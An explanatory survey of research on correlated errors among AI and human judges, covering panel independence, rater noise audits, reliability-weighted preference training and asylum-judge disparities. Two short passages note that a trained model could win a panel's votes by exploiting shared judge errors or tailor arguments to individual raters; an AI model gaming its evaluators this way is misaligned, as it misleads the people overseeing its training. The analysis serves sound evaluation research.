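*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured these correlations in nine models from seven developers. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the panel worth 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

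Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would have been from independent judges. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli calculated that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges across three sets of sentences, about twice as many as the AI panel. But a crowd of people also supplied the correct answers, so a mistake that most people made counted as correct. This probably makes people look more independent than they are.

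Using judges from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between them. Pairs of models from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The most closely correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

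Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test in which each pair has a better and a worse answer:

| Panel | Average judge's accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
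| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was worth the fewest independent judges but was the most accurate, at 93.3%, because its members made few errors. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones raised the panel's worth from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. On 300 pairs about safety, where the leading models were less accurate, the panel of eleven did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for GPT, Claude and Grok. The formula therefore measures how much a panel's agreement is worth as evidence, but a developer cannot use it to choose a panel.

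Panels also vary in whether they beat their best member. In SynthAVE the panel did, while in Kohli's tests it matched the best judge on one task and did worse on three. A developer can identify the best judge only by checking judges against known answers, and without those answers, a panel may still do better than one judge picked blindly. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped Kohli's panel only a little. The most successful stable method closed 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges on one task, and less on the others.

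Shared errors also mislead developers who count every vote as separate evidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs from one category of RewardBench questions. In 28% of the samples, a test that treated the votes as independent found a significant difference, but a test that allowed for shared errors did not. In two other categories, this happened in at most 2% of samples.

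As with ensembles of reward models, an advocate can still win most of a panel's votes by exploiting an error that most of its members share.

### How to audit a rating team

A developer who knows only that raters disagree cannot tell which remedy to use. A noise audit, in which many people judge the same cases under controlled conditions, can separate the causes. For raters who compare pairs of answers, it could work like this:

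1. Choose a few hundred pairs from real work, and add some where the better answer is certain but less attractive, such as a hesitant right answer and a confident wrong one.
2. Have all the raters judge every pair without seeing one another's choices.
3. Some days later, show a random selection again in the same order, mixed with new pairs.
4. Show another selection again with the two answers swapped.
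5. Let raters say that they have no preference.

Repeating items need not add much work. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a benchmark of speech translation in Nigerian languages, included five repeated items in each survey of 630. The answer options also matter, because Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers shift dramatically when people can say "I don't know". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) likewise separates the effect of forcing a choice from mistakes and from real differences in how people read an item.

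The repeats show how much of the disagreement an advocate could learn to predict. Suppose that one rater chooses the first answer in a pair with probability p₁, another chooses it with probability p₂, and neither remembers earlier choices. Then

chance that they disagree = average chance that each reverses their own choice + (p₁ − p₂)²

If raters reverse 18% of their own choices when they judge the same pair of answers again, and two different raters disagree 40% of the time, lasting differences in taste account for the other 22 points of disagreement. If reversals rise to 26% when the answers swap places, order accounts for the 8-point increase. Raters who remember their first choice will look too consistent, so the calculation will overstate differences in taste and understate occasion noise, the variation in one rater's choices from one occasion to the next.

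When raters give scores instead, the spread of their averages also shows level noise. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analysed the scores that three people gave to emojis chosen by language models. Differences in the raters' general leniency made up 29.1% of the variance from raters, items and chance, and their reactions to particular items made up 22.9%. Another 32.6% was unexplained, which would include occasion noise. When the total also included variance from the models, differences between models accounted for 0.7% of it. Gemma-3-27B ranked first with all three raters, but Claude 3 Haiku ranked first when one rater was removed and last when another was removed.

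The same analysis can show whether a developer needs more raters or more items. The reliability of a ranking of models is

V / (V + T/raters + I/items + E/(raters × items))

Here V is the variance from real differences between models, T is the variance from raters' tastes for particular models, I is the variance from items that suit particular models, and E is the variance from everything else. Suppose these are 1, 3, 10 and 60. Three raters and 100 items then give a reliability of 0.43. Increasing the items to 1,000 raises it only to 0.49, while using twelve raters with 100 items raises it to 0.71. The actual reliability in the emoji study was 0.34.

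*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applies similar tools to AI judges that grade essays. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), repeated scores from one AI judge with one prompt had a reliability of 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Reliability fell to 0.74 once the calculation allowed for the choice of model and prompt. Spreading ratings over several models and prompts improved reliability most, and repeating the same run improved it least. Repeats would be more useful with a less steady judge, such as GPT-4o-mini in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, whose repeated scores had a reliability of only 0.58.

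Raters can pass every consistency test that uses repeated items and still be answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Interviews can uncover such differences, but only the pairs with known answers can reveal a bias that all the raters share.

### Giving reliable raters more weight

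Once a developer has several verdicts on each pair, it can give some raters more weight than others. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this without knowing the right answers in advance.

The algorithm assumes that each comparison has one true preference: the first answer, the second or a tie. For each rater, it keeps a table of how likely each verdict is given each true preference. It estimates the true preferences from the verdicts and these tables, then updates the tables from the estimated preferences, repeating both steps until the results settle. A rater's reliability score is the average probability of giving the correct verdict.

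Suppose that two raters who are right 90% of the time choose answer A, and three who are right 60% of the time choose B. Leaving out ties and starting from even odds, the odds in favour of A are

(0.9/0.1)² × (0.4/0.6)³ = 81 × 0.296 = 24

A is therefore the better answer with a probability of 96%, although B won the vote.

The algorithm drops comparisons that it judges to be ties. It then weights the others during training by how far reliable raters agree:

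agreement = 1 + P × log₂ P + (1 − P) × log₂(1 − P)

weight = ½ × [1 + tanh(agreement / λ)]

P is the share of the total reliability score held by raters who chose A, and λ sets how quickly the weight rises with agreement. In the example, each side's reliability scores add up to 1.8, so P is one half and the comparison gets the minimum weight of 0.5, even though the estimate favours A by 24 to 1. No weight can exceed 1, so an evenly split comparison always counts at least half as much as a unanimous one.

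Huang and colleagues tested the method mainly with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and with two of its variants. These are the DPO results for Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. The figures are win rates against older GPT-4 models:

| Preparation of the data | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
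|---|---|---|
| All raters count equally | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Same, without the least confident choices | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full method | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from re-estimating the preferences, which raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, and less came from the weights. Length-corrected AlpacaEval results improved for both models under all three training methods, while Arena-Hard results fell slightly in two cases.

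The lowest reliability scores in MultiPref belonged mainly to people who had rated very few items, so they may reflect a lack of data rather than carelessness. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, did not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each verdict's position in the list in place of a rater's identity. Both benchmarks use AI judges, so the results do not show whether the trained models served different groups of people better.

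### When an unreliable rater is a minority

Assuming one true preference can make the algorithm treat differences in taste as errors. Suppose again that 60% of raters always choose bullet points and 40% always choose plain text. The algorithm can settle on bullets as the true preference every time. It would then rate the other 40% as having zero reliability and count their votes for plain text as evidence for bullets, so training would treat a 60–40 split as unanimous.

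*The Consensus Trap* (2026) makes a broader form of this objection. A team can raise its agreement scores by removing raters who disagree with the rest, and mistake the result for better data. The paper argues that this can silence minorities on subjects such as toxic language, where they may notice harms that others miss.

Repeated items partly solve this problem, because they let a developer check whether raters agree with their own earlier answers. Filtering on this basis would keep the raters who always choose plain text and remove someone who chooses at random. But it can also change whose values count, since the more consistent raters in PluriHarms gave higher harm scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces better reward models.

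Another approach is to model each rater separately. Chen and colleagues train a small add-on to a language model for each of four raters. Each add-on learns to prefer its rater's label and explanation to another rater's for the same item, without treating the other rater as wrong. The add-ons imitated the raters better than prompts or ordinary fine-tuning did.

Separate models do not necessarily protect minorities. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that such methods predict people with popular opinions better, and that more labels from a person did not significantly help. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), using a separate model for each rater widened the agreement gap on posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) offers a compromise by grouping raters who tend to agree, which gives each group's model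 more data.

An accurate model of each rater would also let an advocate tailor its arguments to that rater. A developer could use such models to check how well an AI system serves different groups, without letting the system learn during training who will rate its answers.

### Rules and training for judges

Judges sometimes disagree because the grading rules have a gap. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three people and three AI judges graded essays from the Thai bar exam. In one disputed case, all six noticed the same missing citation, but the rules did not specify which band of marks the answer belonged in. One examiner was strict in all three disputed cases, the other two were generous, and the AI judges fell in between. A clearer rule could remove such disagreement, but candidates would also know exactly what to include. If the rule rewarded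 the wrong thing, every examiner would make the same mistake.

Training people is harder to evaluate. US immigration courts have one of the longest records of trying it. After TRAC reported in 2006 that asylum judges' decisions differed widely, the attorney general ordered a review, and the courts promised more training, mentoring and supervision. GAO reports that all immigration judges received training on asylum disparities at conferences in 2008 and 2009.

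In 2009, TRAC's *Latest Data from Immigration Courts Show Decline in Asylum Disparity* compared judges' denial rates before and after the order. The gap between the strictest and most generous judge had narrowed in 10 of 15 large courts. In 2016, TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* found that it had since widened in 12 of 16. The table shows the gap in percentage points for the four busiest courts in the first study, by fiscal year:

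| Court | 2004–06 | 2007–09 | 2008–10 | 2011–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 81 | 61 | 64 | 57 |
| Miami | 73 | 25 | 28 | 34 |
| Los Angeles | 54 | 47 | 47 | 75 |
| San Francisco | 58 | 46 | 60 | 82 |

The early narrowing had different causes in different cities. In New York, judges who stayed moved closer to their colleagues, as one would hope after training. In Miami, two unusually generous judges had left the bench, and the gap among the middle half of the judges barely changed (12 points before, 11 after). TRAC had no comparison group of untrained judges, so even the New York result only suggests that training helped. TRAC also warned that some judges might be recording refusals as "other completions" instead of denials, which could hide part of the remaining gap.

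The size of the later widening is uncertain. The final period covers six years instead of three, so more judges may have decided enough cases to be counted, and a larger group is more likely to include extreme ones. TRAC suggested that a growing backlog and pressure to decide faster might have contributed, but said the evidence did not establish a link. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* (2017) adds that the government's attention had shifted from reducing disparities to speeding up cases. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) still shows wide gaps, with San Francisco judges' grant rates over six years ranging from 4.8% to 97.1%.

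Changing who the judges are can have a larger effect than training them. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that 279 judges were fired or resigned in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, equal to 38% of those employed beforehand. Among 130 judges who decided cases throughout 2021 to 2026, three quarters also became stricter, with their denial rates rising by 33 percentage points on average. In June 2026, judges denied 94% of asylum claims.

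When nearly every claim fails, judges' denial rates can't differ much, and an applicant would gain little from choosing among them. Similar rates don't show whether the decisions are right. TRAC cautioned in 2009 that the courts should aim to decide correctly rather than become "obsessed with consistency".
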